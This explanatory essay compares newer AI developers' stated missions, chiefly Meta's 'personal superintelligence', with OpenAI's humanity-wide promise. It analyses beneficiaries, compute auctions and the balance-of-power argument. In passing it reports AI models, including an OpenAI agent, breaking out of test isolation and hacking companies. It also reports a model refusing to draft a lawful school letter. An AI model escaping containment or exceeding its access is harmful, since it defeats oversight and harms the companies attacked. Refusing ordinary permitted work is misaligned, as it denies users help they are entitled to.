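# Whom newer AI developers say they serve: personal superintelligence, truth-seeking and sovereign AI

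## What it means to say whom an AI is for

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence usually publish a statement, from one sentence on a website to an essay of several thousand words, explaining what they are building and whom it is meant to benefit. For years the best-known statements named humanity as a whole. Since 2023 several newer companies, and a few older ones that have reorganised themselves around AI, have described their purpose differently, as giving each person a superintelligence, understanding the universe, or making firms and nations independent. These may be different ways to pursue the same goal or different goals, and it takes some care with words to tell which.

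*Superintelligence* here means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that somebody intends for it, and most of this subject depends on who that somebody is. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. When a company releases a model with *open weights*, it publishes these numbers so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The company cannot take the weights back, and a user with the technical skill can remove limits that the company built in.

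### The older promise

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a lower bar than superintelligence. It also says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another party's interests ahead of its own. OpenAI still words its mission the same way. Altman (2026), its chief executive, repeated it in *Our principles* in April 2026, and OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda with it in June.

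Other official versions of OpenAI's mission differ in wording but still name humanity as the beneficiary. US charities describe their missions in annual tax forms, and The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* compares two of OpenAI's. In the form for 2022, the aim was AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form filed in late 2025 omitted both the word "safely" and the clause about money. Gioino (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, connected the change with OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company and with fears that safety would now count for less. The missing "safely" is weak evidence for those fears, though they may be right, because the new sentence is essentially the one from 2018, which also lacked the word (a promise to build "safe and beneficial AGI" follows directly after it). The missing clause about money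 matters more, because in October 2025 the company had announced the arrangement described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, under which investors hold ordinary shares that gain value as the company does.

### Four questions

"Benefits all of humanity" names who should gain. It does not settle who will be typing the instructions. A reader can put four separate questions to any statement of this kind:

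1. Who benefits? The *beneficiary* is the person or group whose good the company names as the AI's purpose.
2. Whose instructions does the AI follow? The *principal* is the person or body whose instructions and goals the AI follows in use.
3. Who sets its limits?
4. What happens when the people it serves want incompatible things?

Even in ordinary cases, the people who benefit from an AI may not be the ones who instruct it or set its limits. Suppose a school buys an AI tutor. The pupils should benefit, the teacher gives the instructions, and the developer, perhaps with the education ministry, decides what the tutor must refuse to do. If a pupil asks for the answer to an exercise that the teacher wants him to struggle with, someone must have decided in advance which of them the tutor obeys. Parents who read "AI for every pupil" in a brochure would learn only who is meant to benefit.

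OpenAI's answers are uneven in the same way. Humanity cannot issue instructions, so somebody else has to. In Altman's account it is mostly the users, and he wants to give them "very broad latitude". The company sets the limits, and he says it should err on the side of caution when it is uncertain. He also wants democratic processes to shape the key decisions about AI, so that they are "not just made by AI labs", though he does not describe such a process. He says little about what should happen when people want incompatible things. He can imagine periods in which OpenAI will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which seems to mean giving users less freedom to make society safer. The company would apparently decide when such a period had begun.

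So even under the older promise, the beneficiary and the principal are different parties, since humanity should gain while individual customers give the orders. Some of the newer missions make them the same person. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg wants AI agents to share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within "legal and safety boundaries". This makes clear whose instructions an agent should follow, but there will be billions of such people, so the question of what to do when their wants are incompatible becomes more pressing.

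### Three kinds of claim

Most claims about who will benefit from AI are of three kinds. A *humanity-wide claim* is that AI will be good for humanity as a whole, including people who never use it. An *each-person claim* is that every individual will get AI that serves his or her own goals. A *national claim* is that AI will serve the economy, security or independence of a country or bloc. These are separate promises, because AI that serves each person's goals is not necessarily good for humanity as a whole.

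Ten fishermen share a lake that holds 500 tonnes of fish and could hold at most 1,000. If S is the stock in tonnes at the start of a year, breeding adds 0.4 × S × (1 − S/1000) tonnes that year, so growth is slow when few fish are left or the lake is crowded. At 500 tonnes, the growth is 100 tonnes a year. Each man catches 10 tonnes a year, so the stock can stay at 500 tonnes indefinitely.

Each of them now gets an AI that works out a perfect plan for a bigger catch, including where to go, at what hour and with which net. Each man doubles his catch to 20 tonnes a year. No AI has made a mistake or disobeyed anyone, and all ten customers are delighted. But together they now take 200 tonnes a year from a lake that can replace at most 100.

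| Year | Stock at start (tonnes) | Growth | Catch | Stock left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 96 | 200 | 296 |
| 3 | 296 | 83 | 200 | 179 |
| 4 | 179 | 59 | 200 | 38 |
| 5 | 38 | 15 | 53 | 0 |

In the fifth year they land the last 53 tonnes and the fishing ends. Each man has caught about 85 tonnes in all. With his old methods he would have passed that total in the ninth year and gone on fishing. (The villagers who bought the fish lose too, and none of the plans was ever for them.)

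Even an adviser clever enough to see this coming would serve its user badly by telling him to hold back. If one man returns to 10 tonnes while the other nine carry on, the lake still empties in the fifth year, and he ends up with about 46 tonnes instead of 85. An agreement that binds all ten would help, and ten clever AIs might well be good at negotiating one. But then a quota and whoever enforces it would save the lake, and a promise that each person's AI will pursue that person's goals includes neither.

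Unlike fish, many of the things people want don't run out. AI can teach ten people Portuguese without leaving less for anyone else, so serving each of them does serve all of them. The claim that AI serves each person therefore supports the claim that it serves humanity only with an extra premise about how people's pursuits affect one another. Altman states that premise briefly when he writes that AI can "empower everyone to achieve their goals" and that "society as a whole will benefit from this". He may be right for most uses, but the premise still needs an argument, especially where people compete for something limited.

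The implication fails in the other direction as well. Suppose a single AI manages the lake for the good of the ten taken together. It finds that the fish breed in a bay where two of the men work, and that closing the bay would raise the sustainable catch from 100 tonnes a year to 130, so it closes the bay. The other eight now catch a little over 16 tonnes each, and the two men lose their living. The eight could give those two their old 10 tonnes each and still keep almost 14 apiece, but the total is the same whether or not they do. Economists call this a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. It would be a Pareto improvement only if it left at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

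"All of humanity" can refer to the total benefit to humanity or to the benefit to each person, and Altman's statements support both readings. He expects AI to be "hugely beneficial on the whole" while OpenAI minimises "local harms", and he also wants a future "where everyone can have an excellent life". The humanity-wide claim as defined above is the weaker reading, about total benefit, so a company can keep that promise without benefiting every person.

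A border through the lake, with five fishermen on each side, illustrates the national claim. If only the northerners have the AI and it finds the shoals first, they might take 80 of the 100 tonnes and leave 20 for the south. The north would gain, but the combined catch would not increase. The northern fishermen would not need their own AIs, since their government could run the system and spend the proceeds on its navy. If the breeding bay is on the northern side, closing it may make the two countries richer overall but the north poorer. If all ten men have loyal personal AIs that run on the servers of a company in a third country, each man gets what he wants, but that company or its government can stop both fleets from fishing within an afternoon. *Sovereign AI*, meaning AI that a state or organisation can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier, is supposed to remove that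 dependence.

The three claims could all be true together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Companies often make more than one of them. Meta's essay about empowering every individual, for example, has a section titled "Ensuring American Leadership".

### The newer missions

Six companies matter most for the comparison with OpenAI.

- Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg, its chief executive, used Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* to announce the aim of bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone".
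- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models. Musk announced it on 12 July 2023 with a mission to "understand the true nature of the universe", as Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, reported.
- Mistral AI is a French developer that dates its founding to April 2023, when the aim was to put frontier AI (the most capable of its day) "in everyone's hands". Mistral AI now words the mission as to "make frontier AI open to all".
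- Safe Superintelligence is the company of Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. Safe Superintelligence Inc. announces "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", a line that the blog post *Safe Superintelligence Inc* (2024) was already quoting on 20 June 2024.
- Thinking Machines Lab is the company of Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, and its launch on 18 February 2025 is the subject of Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025). Thinking Machines Lab wants everyone to be able to "make AI work for their unique needs and goals".
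- Microsoft joined the list on 6 November 2025, when Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, committed the AI division he leads to a technology "explicitly designed only to serve humanity".

Meta and Thinking Machines Lab say their AI is for each person, and Microsoft says its AI is for humanity as a whole. Mistral is harder to place, because "open to all" sounds like a promise to individuals, but the company describes its business as AI for enterprises and governments and counts the French defence ministry among its customers. In April 2026 it also published a playbook proposing measures to keep Europe's innovators from falling behind, which is a national claim made on behalf of a bloc.

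xAI and Safe Superintelligence fit none of the three kinds easily, because each names an achievement where the others name a beneficiary. Humanity does come into xAI's purpose, as the party that is to do the understanding: SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Musk's mission as to "enable humanity to understand the universe". From Safe Superintelligence's founding statement one learns what the company will build and not for whom. It is perhaps worth knowing that Musk, Sutskever and Murati all came from OpenAI. Three of the six missions come from people who had known the older promise from the inside.

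### What such statements are evidence of

A mission statement is good evidence of what a company wants people to believe about it, and companies often write one for a particular audience. The pages of Safe Superintelligence Inc. and Suleyman both end by inviting engineers to apply for a job, and SpaceX wrote its statement for people deciding whether to buy its shares. The statements may still be sincere. When a company argues for its mission, anyone can check the argument, whatever the motive for publishing it, and critics can compare the company's written promises with what it later does.

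It is much weaker as a forecast of that conduct. Altman says OpenAI must be ready to "update our positions as we learn more", and he promises to be transparent about the changes. Omissions matter too. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, but Zuckerberg's essay never mentions it, as PPC Land reported in *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. The omission does not prove that advertisers will influence anyone's personal agent, but the essay does not help readers judge whether the agent will follow the instructions of advertisers, the user's most obvious commercial rival.

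A mission occasionally has legal force. OpenAI's for-profit arm is now a *public benefit corporation*, a US company form whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. According to OpenAI, the law requires the arm to advance its stated mission of benefiting all of humanity, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors and can replace them. In decisions such as pricing, the mission is one consideration among several. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, stresses that OpenAI made a concession to secure it, which requires directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security.

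## Personal superintelligence: what Meta promises each person

Zuckerberg used the phrase "personal superintelligence" inside Meta before he used it in public. On 30 June 2025, a month before his public letter, he told staff in a memo that he was creating a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and described the company's vision as "personal superintelligence for everyone". Goldman (2025) quoted the memo that day in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*.

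*Personal superintelligence* is Meta's name for a very capable AI agent that knows one person and works toward that person's goals. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending a message or booking a flight, as well as answering questions.) In Meta's letter, Zuckerberg expected the agent to learn about its user through glasses and other devices that see and hear what their wearer sees and hears all day. The goals he had in mind were mostly private, such as having adventures, being a better friend and growing into "the person you aspire to be". He also thought people would spend less time in productivity software.

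It is harder to say how much of this needs a superintelligence. In Meta's essay of 10 August 2026, he describes his own agent, which monitors his sleep, comments on his training and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. A good coach and a cookbook could provide most of that help. He also foresees "personal biologists" who use superintelligence to formulate treatments, which would be much harder to do without it. "Personal superintelligence" therefore covers both a product that people can already use and one that Meta has yet to build. The existing product is Muse, an agent that Meta released to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms for users and "negotiate on their behalf".

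### What the later texts add

The 2025 letter contained much about what people would get but very little about why the result would be safe. Zuckerberg (2026), in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a *Wall Street Journal* article of 28 July, tried to address this with three principles: prosperity comes from empowering individuals; the main purpose of superintelligence is invention; and safety rests on a *balance of power*, in which people's AI agents check one another and no single actor dominates. The 6,500-word August essay repeats much of the article and adds practical commitments, including a private mode, free versions for billions of people and an auction for computing power.

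Zuckerberg argues from history that empowering individuals makes everyone better off. He writes that people pursuing their own aspirations have always driven progress, and mentions the brothers in a bicycle shop who believed people could fly and the bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity. The apprentice, Michael Faraday, did his electrical research on the staff of the Royal Institution in London, though Zuckerberg does allow for institutional help when he says that big ideas rarely come from institutions "alone". A larger problem is that he picks only people whose ambitions turned out to help others. The ten fishermen who emptied their lake were also pursuing their own aspirations. His examples make it plausible that empowering individuals often benefits everyone, but they give no way of telling in advance when it will.

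Zuckerberg contrasts invention with automation, and his argument depends on *compute*, the computing power that AI models run on. He argues that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but there is no limit to the useful things an AI might invent for them. Compute will always be finite, so using it for one task means giving up another. If inventing new things is worth more than automating existing jobs, people will use compute for inventing, and the jobs will survive. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, objects that invention and automation go together for businesses. He seems right, since a machine that sorts parcels is an invention that also replaces the people who sorted them. Zuckerberg himself concedes in the *Journal* article that the effect on jobs may be negative if AI is used more for automation than for invention.

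In the private mode, as he describes it, not even Meta could see a user's information or let anyone else see it. This would be a large change from the policies for Meta AI, the company's existing assistant. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), those policies let it train on nearly every interaction, though Meta had recently added an incognito mode. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also promised at Muse's launch to keep conversations away from advertising.

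Zuckerberg compares the private mode with WhatsApp, whose servers pass on encrypted messages that only the phones at either end can read. But an agent has to read a message to act on it, so the model must run either on the user's own device or on servers that Meta itself cannot look into. Private mode is also in tension with another proposal in the essay, that AI companies help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems. If Meta cannot see what users ask for, it will have to build any limits it wants into the model beforehand.

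### Alignment with the user

Zuckerberg defines alignment to mean that agents should "share a person's goals and values" within "legal and safety boundaries". By contrast, he accuses other labs of using alignment to enforce "a centralized set of values". His definition covers only whose goals an AI system should pursue, not the separate technical problem of getting it to pursue any intended goal reliably.

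Newton's main complaint is that the essay treats AI safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether anyone controls the systems. Recent events supported him. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked them why Meta thinks that it or anyone else could control something far more capable than people. A model that breaks out of a test does not share anyone's goals, including the user's, so the technical problem of control is just as hard under Meta's definition as under any other.

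Zuckerberg replies that the market will show whether Meta has solved alignment. He argues that people won't hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He later writes that this follows "by definition", but it doesn't. Billions of people use Facebook, and few of them would take this as proof that its feed serves their interests. Wide use of agents shows that people trust them, and trust is good evidence only where people can check the work. A user can check a restaurant booking, but she can't easily tell whether the insurance policy her agent picked was the best of forty or the one whose seller pays a commission. The more her agent's abilities exceed hers, the less of its work she can check.

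He also writes about a person's goals, values and interests as if they were the same. Suppose a man who has sworn off gambling asks his agent to place a bet. Placing it would give him what he wants now but go against his earlier decision and probably his interests. The phrase "share a person's goals" does not settle whether the agent should place the bet, so Meta will have to choose a default for people in his position.

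The essay's one example of alignment gone wrong is a "leading model" that, Zuckerberg writes, refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents because it judged standardised testing to be unethical. As PPC Land noted, he doesn't identify the model, so outsiders can't check what the user had asked for. If it happened as he tells it, the refusal was silly, because the letter was legal and endangered nobody, and reasonable people disagree about testing. An agent built to Meta's definition would write the letter, but so would one built to Altman's promise of "very broad latitude" for users. The case is therefore a weak reason to redefine alignment, though it is a good reason to train models better.

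Suppose the head teacher wants his letter to claim that test scores rose by a fifth when they barely moved. That may be fraud, which the legal boundary would probably rule out. A harder case is a letter that gives accurate scores but leaves out that the school encourages its weakest pupils to stay at home on test days. This may well be legal and puts nobody in danger, but it misleads parents, who are not the agent's users, about a choice they will live with for years. If Meta trains its agent to write this letter as asked, it puts the user's goals ahead of candour towards other people. Training the agent to refuse, or to suggest adding the missing fact, means applying a value that the head teacher doesn't share. Meta has to take a position either way, and readers can't tell which one it has taken from the phrase "legal and safety boundaries".

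### A landlord and a tenant

The difficulty grows when both parties have agents. Suppose a tenant and her landlord each use one to negotiate her lease renewal. He would rather find a new tenant than accept less than $1,400 a month, and she would rather move than pay more than $1,700. Any rent in between leaves both better off than if she moved out, but each extra dollar he gains is a dollar she loses, so no advance in alignment will produce a rent that gives both of them what they want.

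Two loyal agents could still help by settling in a minute what might otherwise take weeks of emails, or by finding a trade that neither person had thought of. If new windows would cost the landlord $40 a month over the lease and are worth $100 a month to the tenant, installing them creates a gain of $60 a month for the two to share.

But an agent's loyalty to its user can also work against other people. Suppose the landlord's agent finds in the tenant's public posts that her daughter has just started at a nearby school. It could infer that she would pay nearly $1,700 and hold out for that. Should it be allowed to do so, or to mention a second applicant who does not exist? The law forbids some bluffs in some places, and nobody's safety is at stake, so the developer has to decide in training how hard an agent may press a person who isn't its user. If both agents are Muse, Meta decides for both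 sides. Lawyers in most countries may not represent both sides of a dispute, partly because nobody can be fully loyal to two opponents.

Zuckerberg writes that "no technological solution" can align with everyone's opposing interests at once, and he uses this to argue against building a single benevolent superintelligence. He proposes instead that people's agents compete on roughly equal terms, as good lawyers do. This would protect a tenant only to the extent that her agent is a match for her landlord's, and a landlord who owns four hundred flats can afford much more compute.

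### The compute auction

More compute generally lets a model work longer or try more approaches, which improves its results. Zuckerberg promises free versions "accessible to billions of people". For anyone who wants to pay for more compute, he proposes a "dynamic auction mechanism". He says it will guarantee everyone "the lowest price possible" and direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable".

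He doesn't give the auction's rules, but one common design fits the description. The seller divides its spare capacity into equal blocks and collects bids. The highest bidders get the blocks, and each pays the highest losing bid. If the price were any lower, more people would want a block than could have one, so in that sense the price is the lowest possible. "Dynamic" presumably means the price rises and falls with demand through the day.

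Suppose one block is left tonight and two people want it. A woman with $2,000 has a son with an undiagnosed illness that is getting worse, and her agent could use the block to compare his records with every published case. She would pay $1,000 for it, half of what she has. A man with $5 million wants a film of his dog winning the Battle of Waterloo for a party tomorrow, and he would pay $1,250, one four-thousandth of what he has.

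| Bidder | Wealth | Share he or she would give up | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother seeking a diagnosis | $2,000 | 1/2 | $1,000 |
| Man who wants the dog film | $5,000,000 | 1/4,000 | $1,250 |

The man gets the block and pays $1,000. If the share of their wealth people would give up is a fair measure of how much they care, the mother cares about the block 2,000 times as much as he does. She loses because a bid is that share multiplied by the bidder's wealth, and his wealth is 2,500 times hers.

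Economists make the same point more generally. Let *u* be the benefit that a person expects from the block, and let *λ* be how much one extra dollar matters to that person, who will then bid at most about *u*/*λ*. An extra dollar matters far less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a rich person's *λ* is small and even a trivial benefit produces a large bid. An auction that gives capacity to the highest bidders maximises the sum of *u*/*λ*, which is value weighted by wealth. Very few people would recognise that as what we "collectively find most valuable". Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* makes the same objection, that an auction measures willingness and ability to pay.

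Building more data centres is only a partial solution, because new bidders can arrive. With two blocks for sale and only these two bidders, the mother gets one. But if a company that wants to train an advertising system expects to make $3,000 from a block, it can bid up to that amount, and she is again the highest bidder to go without. In an auction, compute flows to invention, as Zuckerberg hopes, only when inventors outbid the firms that want to automate.

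The auction still has some merit. Among people with similar amounts of money, it separates urgent uses from idle ones, and a student who can wait until four in the morning will pay less. A queue would have been no better for the mother if the man had joined it first. The proceeds could also help pay for the free versions, which are the best reply to the example because the mother may never need to bid.

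Whether she needs to depends on how much compute a free user gets, and Zuckerberg gives no figure. If her search takes 1,000 hours on one chip and the free version allows 10 hours a day, she will have her answer in 100 days. If it allows 200 hours a day, she will have it in five. A modest allowance is probably enough for most purposes, and a free tutor would be very good for a child whose parents could never pay for one, whatever the rich do with their compute. A fixed allowance helps the tenant much less, because her success depends on how her agent compares with the landlord's.

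An auction could use credits instead of money. If everyone received 100 credits a month that nobody could buy or sell, the mother would bid all of hers and the man perhaps two. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, suggests something a little like this, "civic compute credits" that data centre owners would have to set aside for nonprofits, local governments and schools. Goodman, a law professor, is more concerned with who owns the compute than with how they sell it. In Zuckerberg's plan, Meta and a few other companies decide how much compute to offer the public and how much to keep for their own projects, so she also wants to require them to disclose who gets their capacity, including themselves. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, counts Meta among five companies that own two-thirds of the world's compute.

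### Rivals, central direction and the dole

Meta's promise is appealing partly because of the alternative Zuckerberg contrasts it with. In the 2025 letter, he wrote that others in the industry want superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He didn't name anyone, but VentureBeat read the line as a criticism of OpenAI.

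Parts of this view appear in writing by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's Charter sets the bar for AGI at doing most economically valuable work, which is not far from automating all of it. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a national fund, financed by taxes on large companies and land, that would pay every adult American a yearly sum in cash and shares. Such a payment would be a shareholder's dividend rather than a dole, though the difference might seem small to someone with no other income. In April 2026, Altman wrote that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part in the value that AI creates.

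The charge of central direction fits OpenAI much less well. Seven weeks before Meta's letter, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that it was "critically important to widely distribute access to superintelligence". TechRadar quoted him at the time as wanting it "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated". Later in 2025 he spoke of a "personal AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, and Simo described OpenAI's plan to turn ChatGPT into a "personal super-assistant" in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. By June 2026, OpenAI's stated aims were nearly the same as Meta's. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list among OpenAI's main goals to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", and they write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want".

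Two months before Zuckerberg's August essay, OpenAI had promised almost exactly what he was promising. Its published position isn't the view he describes, though somebody in the industry may well hold that view, perhaps in private. The clearest remaining difference between the two is over who may slow frontier development. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, whereas Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could be dangerous.

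In the August essay he no longer says that other labs want humanity to live on a dole. He makes the more modest charge that most of them build AI "for companies, governments, or other institutions". Fortune (2026) gives this some support, observing that OpenAI's and Google's newest agents lean towards office work and that companies use Anthropic's for increasingly autonomous tasks. But a difference in the focus of this year's products is much smaller than a disagreement about how humanity should support itself.

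In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly thinks Zuckerberg's comparison is misconceived, whoever Meta's rivals are, because it offers only a choice between an elite that controls superintelligence and a Meta that distributes it. Daly points to other options, such as independent audits, liability for harm and publicly funded research. Most of these would constrain Meta as much as its competitors, and a government could adopt them without taking away anyone's personal agent.

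### Meta's answers to the four questions

Meta says it serves each person. Zuckerberg expects humanity as a whole to benefit too, through the combined effects of what individuals do with their agents.

The principal is the user, which can be a business as well as a person. Zuckerberg wants "as many people and businesses as possible" to have agents aligned to their own goals, so a firm's agent will serve the firm's goals even when it works alongside an employee.

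The law and Meta both set limits. Under a new arrangement, the company's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This gives people other than Zuckerberg a formal power to say no, but he has enough votes to choose the directors, which weakens this check. He acknowledges that Meta is "a founder-controlled company". He wants governments to see unfinished models early so that they can fix weaknesses in critical systems, but he opposes a rigid review that every release would have to pass.

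When users want incompatible things, their agents compete, and when users want the same compute, the highest bidder gets it. Zuckerberg proposes no new body to settle these conflicts, so existing courts and legislatures would have to deal with any unfair results.

Zuckerberg makes one exception to the rule that people direct the AI, for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems in a repeating loop. He believes that any lab that refuses to let its AI do this will fall behind, so he would set aside part of the compute for this work and keep "the significant majority" for people's own goals. He writes that an AI improving itself in this way is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". The AI itself would then be the principal for that part of the compute. He does not say how large the part would be.

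## The argument that many personal AIs keep each other in check

An AI that serves one person faithfully can still help to ruin things for everyone, as the ten fishermen found, so Meta needs a further argument to get from serving each person to benefiting humanity. Zuckerberg's argument is the balance of power. He spreads it across Meta's August 2026 essay, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

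1. People's values and interests conflict.
2. A single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others'.
3. If everyone has a superintelligent agent, the agents will check one another and nobody will dominate.
4. So the safest course is to distribute superintelligence as widely as possible.

### One superintelligence for everyone

The first premise is hard to deny, but people also agree about a great deal. Hardly anyone wants a pandemic, so a rule that no AI may help start one would stop almost nobody from doing what they want. Zuckerberg accepts this in practice, since he wants "legal and safety boundaries" around every agent. Conflicting values are a good reason for a developer to stay out of arguments about standardised testing, but they don't determine how much it should forbid to everyone.

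Research on how one AI might serve many people supports the second premise. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI serving many people needs some rule for combining what they want. The standard way of training a model on many people's preferences is equivalent to a Borda count, in which an option gets one point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

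Suppose five neighbours ask one AI what to build on an empty plot. Three of them want a library most, then a park, then a car park. The other two want a park most, then a car park, then a library. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one, the library gets 6 points, the park 7 and the car park 2, so the AI recommends the park. The library would have won a simple vote for first choices by three to two. Both rules are reasonable, and whichever one the AI uses will favour some neighbours over others.

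Giving every neighbour an agent doesn't remove the difficulty. The plot still has room for only one building, and bargaining among five agents will also favour somebody, probably whoever has the best agent or the most patience. Zuckerberg could reply that the losers would at least keep some power to reopen the question. That is a better argument against a single superintelligence than the argument about values. Every government favours some values over others, but people can usually correct or replace a government, and they might not be able to do either with a system that far exceeded them in ability.

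### Two lawyers and a judge

Zuckerberg supports the third premise mainly with thought experiments. In one, a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects that courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has much better lawyers. This is plausible, because a tenant who now faces her landlord's solicitor alone would do far better with a free AI agent of similar skill.

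But a courtroom is an unusually favourable place for this to work. Both sides are trying to persuade, so equal skill more or less cancels out. The claimant has to state her claim and the defendant gets time to answer, so neither can win by acting first. A neutral judge decides the case and can make both sides comply, and the loser can often appeal. Without the judge, the stronger client could eventually ignore the arguments and impose an outcome, however good the lawyers were. The court does most of the checking in this example, and distributing more agents doesn't create more courts.

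Like Zuckerberg's similar example about businesses, the example also compares only two situations: either a single person has the superintelligent lawyer, or everybody has an equally good one. Meta's compute auction would produce something in between. Hammond and colleagues call differences in the number and strength of people's agents "agentic inequality". They expect the problem to grow if paying for more compute buys a stronger agent more directly than it used to. Stronger agents could out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones in ways that regulators might struggle to catch.

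### Burglars and locks

Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example has the same form. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, he argues, people would use it to find and repair security flaws. He mentions the good security record of widely used open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. He also mentions Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which recently used openly available models to patch its systems after a security incident.

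That incident supports his argument more strongly than he suggests. According to Platformer, the attacker was an OpenAI agent that the company was running internally in what should have been an isolated test. So publicly available models helped repair damage done by a model the public could not use, but only after the break-in had happened.

Unlike opposing lawyers, attackers and defenders have different jobs. An attacker needs only one way in and chooses when to strike, while a defender has to close every way in without knowing when an attack will come. No one can make attackers wait while a hospital installs an update.

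Suppose the hospital's software has 1,000 flaws and its AI finds and fixes 99% of them, leaving 10. An attacker has a different AI that is just as good, and it also finds 99% of the flaws, independently of which ones the hospital's AI found. It will find nine or ten of the remaining 10, so the hospital is vulnerable even to an attacker whose AI is no better than its own. If the attacker has the same AI and it finds the same 990 flaws, he has none to exploit, provided the hospital finished its repairs before he looked. A clinic that installs updates once a month may be vulnerable to him for weeks.

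Defenders could still win in the long run, because a properly repaired flaw stays repaired. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", which presumably means that mathematical proofs would rule out whole classes of flaw. If he is right, attackers will eventually have far fewer flaws to find. The danger is in the period before that, when releasing a capable model to everybody on the same day leaves the clinic a month behind attackers.

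For this reason other companies have given defenders access first. Ella Markianos, also writing in Platformer, reports that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to selected cyber defenders and that Anthropic had a similar programme for its Mythos model. Zuckerberg also wants the government to have unfinished models early, and perhaps "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. A head start for defenders is sensible, but it deliberately creates an imbalance of power, and somebody has to decide who gets the head start.

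### When one success is enough

Newton's sharpest objection is that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. People usually make a technology safer by learning from its accidents, but this fails if the first accident is bad enough.

Suppose a billion people have a personal superintelligence and one in a million of them wants to cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that each of those people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding with an agent's help. Then the expected number of catastrophes is

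1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1.

The other 999,999,000 users may be well-meaning and have scrupulous agents, but they don't reduce this figure unless they do something that stops the thousand. Ordinary checks depend on how people behave on average. One dishonest shopkeeper among a thousand honest ones does limited harm because customers can go elsewhere, but people have no such way to avoid a pandemic.

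A catastrophe isn't certain even when the expected number is one. If the thousand attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If they all depend on whether one method works, there may be a 0.1% chance that all thousand succeed and a 99.9% chance that none does, which still gives an expected number of one. The real chance of a catastrophe could lie anywhere between 0.1% and 63%. The inputs are invented, so the calculation is mainly useful for seeing how much the defences must achieve.

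| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one, if attempts are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

To get the risk down to 1%, defenders have to make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed. If a thousand new people try every year, a 1% annual risk adds up to nearly 10% over a decade.

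Restricting access would instead reduce the number of attempts. If only 10,000 vetted scientists had the dangerous abilities, with the same odds as before, the expected number would fall from 1 to 0.00001. Zuckerberg answers that restriction is also dangerous, because the few who hold the power might misuse it. He is right that the calculation leaves this out. A fair comparison would need an estimate of that risk, and nobody has a good one.

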